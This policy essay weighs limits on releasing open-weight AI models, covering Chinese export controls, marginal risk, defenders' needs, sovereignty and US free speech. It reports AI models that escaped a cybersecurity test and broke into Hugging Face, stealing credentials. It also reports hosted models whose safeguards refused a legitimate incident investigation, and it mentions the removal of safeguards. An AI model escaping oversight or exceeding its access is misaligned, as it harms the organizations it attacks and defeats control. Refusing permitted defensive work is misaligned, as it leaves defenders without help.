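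In October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of export controls. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes broader controls that would apply to leading models in general. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempt API access to hosted models.

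The draft treats handing over a model more strictly than selling its answers, which is consistent with the calculation of expected harm. But its purpose is to keep valuable technology in China, so the controls could cover a harmless model because it is among the best and let a dangerous one leave the country because it contains no listed technology. It is also unclear whether posting weights on a public website would count as overseas deployment. If it did, the rule would be one of the strongest limits on release anywhere.

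One part of the draft does overlap with the red line on cyberattack. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3, Z.ai's vulnerability-finding model, was already available for download when that article appeared on October 22. Developers have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), but registration is not approval, and the final catalogue has not been published.

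Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This is still largely true outside the EU. An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model, so the developer with the loosest rule decides what is available to everyone.

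## The case against limits on release

If one lax developer can supply every attacker, a limit on release may burden careful developers and protect nobody. People give several other reasons not to limit the release of open-weight models, even if behavioral red lines cannot bind them. Some of these reasons count against any limit, but others count only against a limit that covers too many models. Those would not apply to a narrow limit with a high threshold, which might cover only models that testers can turn into substantial help with a pandemic weapon.

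### What a release adds

People who want to cause harm already have search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and older models. Blocking a release that adds nothing to these would take a useful model away from everyone without stopping any attack. Regulators should therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a framework in early 2024. For each threat, they asked what people could already do without open-weight models, how well existing defenses worked, and what evidence there was that the models made things worse. They judged the research at the time insufficient to show whether the models did.

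The US government reached a similar position that summer. On President Biden's orders, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had studied powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA (2024) recommended against restricting the weights of "currently available systems". Rather than restrict weights or simply accept or promote openness, NTIA wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act, possibly by restricting access. It acknowledged that its report offered little insight into future releases. Six months later, the Commerce Department left published models out of its first controls on weights, reasoning that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

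Both decisions were about the models of the time. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that an open-weight model gave an attacker much more help than a search engine did. But Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a company's network in simulations, which a search engine can't do, and it does so about as well as the restricted hosted model Claude Mythos 5.

Supporters of open release can still compare a new model with other models, and this argument often holds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model when OpenAI tested it on hands-on biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release therefore added very little to what other models could already do, though the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's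 estimate for human experts.

How much risk an open-weight model appears to add can depend on what it is compared with. Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers compare it with existing tools and proprietary models. But a hosted model's safeguards keep attackers from using its full abilities, so an open-weight model that only matches those abilities could still add a lot of risk. They also concede that most evaluations don't compare models with such baselines systematically, and that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm will follow. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who could get past its refusals.

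Judging each release by its marginal risk can also let total risk grow in many small steps, as Wallace and colleagues warned when they tested gpt-oss. To prevent this, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes setting a tolerable level of risk before making any comparisons. Risk won't necessarily grow this way, because better defenses can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

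The reasoning can fail even without a series of small steps. Suppose two companies each finish a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and both plan to publish in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, because the other model will be out anyway. Both publish, and the public now has two dangerous models. A threshold that applied to both companies would have stopped both releases.

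A more modest objection remains, and it is correct. Once a dangerous model is public, stopping another just like it achieves little, unless the second is much cheaper to run or easier to use. A limit on release is therefore most valuable for the first model that crosses the line, and marginal risk does not justify publishing that model.

### What defenders gain

In July 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the security company CrowdStrike, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Many outside teams can examine an open-weight model, find its faults and develop safeguards for it. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relied on a few of them, one failure could hurt everyone. The signatories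 concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of the weights once they release them.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model, since each one creates demand for its chips. But one signatory, Hugging Face, had just had an experience that supports the letter.

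An AI agent system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company investigated with its own AI agents, which at first ran on leading hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked this work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

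Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The investigation took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had never published the weights of these models, and at least one of them was unreleased.

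This is good evidence that defenders need some open-weight models, but weaker evidence against a limit with a high threshold. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run in-house and that would read an attack log without refusing. It didn't need one that could take over a company network by itself, a task at which GLM-5.2 was well behind the best hosted models. A limit could have allowed GLM-5.2 and still covered a much stronger model.

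Providers could also approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. That would help a large company with time to apply, but not a company that hasn't applied before an attack begins or whose contracts forbid sending customer data to an outside provider. The lesson Hugging Face draws from the incident is to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

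A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defense would take years even in the best case. He compares that defense to Operation Warp Speed, the US program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. Vaccine researchers do need capable models, but a host can check who they are. The defenders' objection is therefore weak against a limit aimed at pandemic weapons, but serious against a broad limit on models with hacking skills.

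### Power, research and national autonomy

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI systems, Hall reports. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses the same worry in terms of ownership. People truly own only the models they can download, and they can use any other model only while a company allows it, on the company's conditions. If AI becomes necessary for most work, whoever can cut off access to it will have great power over everyone else.

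The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 made this worry concrete. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive license and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The article treats all three as responses to the order. Training a large model takes longer than a day, so the order probably affected the marketing more than the models, but the sellers evidently expected customers to fear being cut off.

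Gomes argues against limits on release on behalf of poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions that offer the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. Most governments can't train a leading model, but many can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language and institutions. By one estimate, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, but Gomes argues that a country that buys cheap access to a foreign provider's model still depends on that provider.

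Gomes predicts that restriction without a good alternative would push people toward hidden uses of AI and providers with less oversight. The evidence comes from restrictions on other things. Smugglers moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months, and 69% of the organizations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade rules about things they can get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about weights that a developer never publishes, because someone would have to steal those first. The prediction is more convincing when similar weights are available from another country.

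Open weights also don't guarantee independence. A country that builds its services on Chinese models depends on China for the next version. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 as a possible shift away from its long support for open-weight models, and links that shift to other countries' control over their own AI. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a cutoff by Beijing could hurt the start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models more than China's own industry. Another Lawfare article compares the models to the cheap telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. The country needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power.

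The comparison with telecoms is limited, because a model that a government has downloaded keeps working whatever Beijing does. Nobody can switch off someone else's copy, which gives governments the autonomy Gomes values but also makes behavioral red lines unenforceable. No rule can give governments that security and deny it to criminals who download the same file. A threshold can only determine the models for which autonomy matters more than control.

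Independent research would suffer too. Hanna Foerster of Cambridge told Hall that some providers offer special access to researchers who study defensive security, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Most of what the public knows about how easily safeguards can be removed comes from people who downloaded a model and tried. If the law kept every capable model closed, this work would be left to the companies' staff and outsiders they approve. A high threshold would leave researchers plenty of models to study, and a law could require developers to give independent teams access to the rest.

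A high threshold does much less to address concentrated power. It leaves ordinary businesses and most governments with useful models, but a few companies would control the most powerful ones, which could not be openly released. Supporters of a limit have to accept that drawback and reduce it by other means, such as rules against arbitrarily cutting off customers.

### What one country can achieve alone

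Stoica also doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading, since malicious actors could get comparable ones elsewhere. Chinese companies already publish most of the capable open-weight models. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would make the world less safe. Chinese models with weaker safeguards would spread further, and the United States would lose the chance to spread better ones. The United States would also have less influence in negotiations, because if no American open-weight model were capable enough to be subject to proposed safety standards, China could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. An article from Brookings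 calls policies that impede American open-weight models the greatest single potential threat to US leadership in AI. But that claim is about competition, and a country could lead in AI while everyone became less safe.

The effect of a limit adopted by one country alone depends on how its models compare with the best that people can already download. Suppose the United States forbade its companies to publish any model better at hacking than the strongest Chinese open-weight model. The leading American companies already withhold their best weights, so the rule would change little at first, but it would stop them from giving away their lead. A rule against publishing weaker American models would protect nobody, because attackers would use the Chinese ones.

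A sensible threshold set by one country alone would therefore have to rise whenever developers elsewhere released a better model. It would then only preserve that country's head start and would no longer be a red line. This objection applies to any such threshold, however narrow, unless other countries adopt similar limits.

China might adopt such limits for its own reasons. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see Beijing moving toward a system in which developers could release basic models freely, would have to submit leading ones to a security review, and would keep the most sensitive ones inside China. They also say Beijing will be reluctant to give up open weights, because open release helps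 make up for China's shortage of computing power, gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, and takes advantage of the lack of US legal tools to regulate published weights.

Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Ministry said the controls in the October draft were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. But it also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public.

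The best chance of a shared limit may be in biology. Amodei wrote in July that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. Amodei thinks it might, at least to prevent biological attacks, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

Some of the strongest advocates of American open-weight models already accept tests before release. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Neither proposal would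 stop a Chinese release, but both would make a safety test a condition of public support instead of a burden that only American companies carry.

### Free speech in the United States

American law adds an obstacle that most other countries don't have. The First Amendment protects speech, and publishing the file of numbers that makes up a model may count as speech. In the 1990s the US government required a license to export encryption software, which included posting it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that his source code was speech and the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the Supreme Court never settled the question.

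A court might treat a model's weights differently from source code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas a computer produces weights, and a person reading them would see only billions of numbers. But researchers do study weights and build on one another's published models, much as scientists do with published data. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

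Another argument against limits on release is based on free speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is speech, not conduct, and opposes letting the government decide which outputs AI may give. If that is right, a law that forced hosted models to refuse certain questions would also face a First Amendment challenge, although US law gives less protection to speech that knowingly helps someone commit a crime. Free speech is therefore no reason to prefer a behavioral red line to a limit on release, since the red line restricts the content of answers more directly.

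The more difficult problem is that a limit on release has to apply before the weights are published to do any good, because later punishment cannot retrieve the copies. This makes the limit legally vulnerable, since American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish and usually prefer that the government punish unlawful speech afterward.

A narrow limit would have a better chance in court, because the government could point to a specific, grave danger and show that the limit leaves nearly all publishing alone. It would also help to include the protections courts have demanded of other licensing systems, such as clear criteria, a quick decision and a prompt appeal to a judge. Classified thresholds like those in President Trump's June 2026 order would do badly by that standard, since a developer can't challenge a test it isn't allowed to see. Even a narrow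 licensing rule with these protections might fail if courts decided that weights are fully protected speech.

### Whether a narrow limit would stay narrow

A high threshold addresses the objections about research and defenders only as long as the limits apply to few models. Critics of Anthropic's call for mandatory tests suspect a broader aim. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good."

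That suspicion would be justified if a law required safeguards that nobody can remove. No such safeguards exist, so the law would block the release of nearly every model, including harmless ones. Özcan and colleagues propose a more flexible approach, in which a model's assessed risk determines how openly the developer may release it. A test of what the model can do after tampering would fit that approach, since a model that contains little information about weapons could pass without any safeguards.

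For biological weapons, a limit on release could probably stay narrow as models improve, because developers can filter out much of the specialist virology and still publish a useful model. If someone can restore the missing knowledge too easily, the developer can try again with a stricter filter.

Filtering is much less effective against hacking, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. A threshold that covers only a few exceptional models this year might therefore cover every good programming model next year. As its critics fear, the limit would then leave companies like Hugging Face without capable models to run on their own machines, and governments without any of their own.

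A fixed delay might work better than an indefinite ban for models with new hacking skills. If developers held back the weights for, say, six months, software makers could use a hosted version to find and fix flaws before every attacker had the same tool. After the weights came out, the fixes would still protect organizations that had installed them, but not others. A six-month delay would also do little against a new biological virus.
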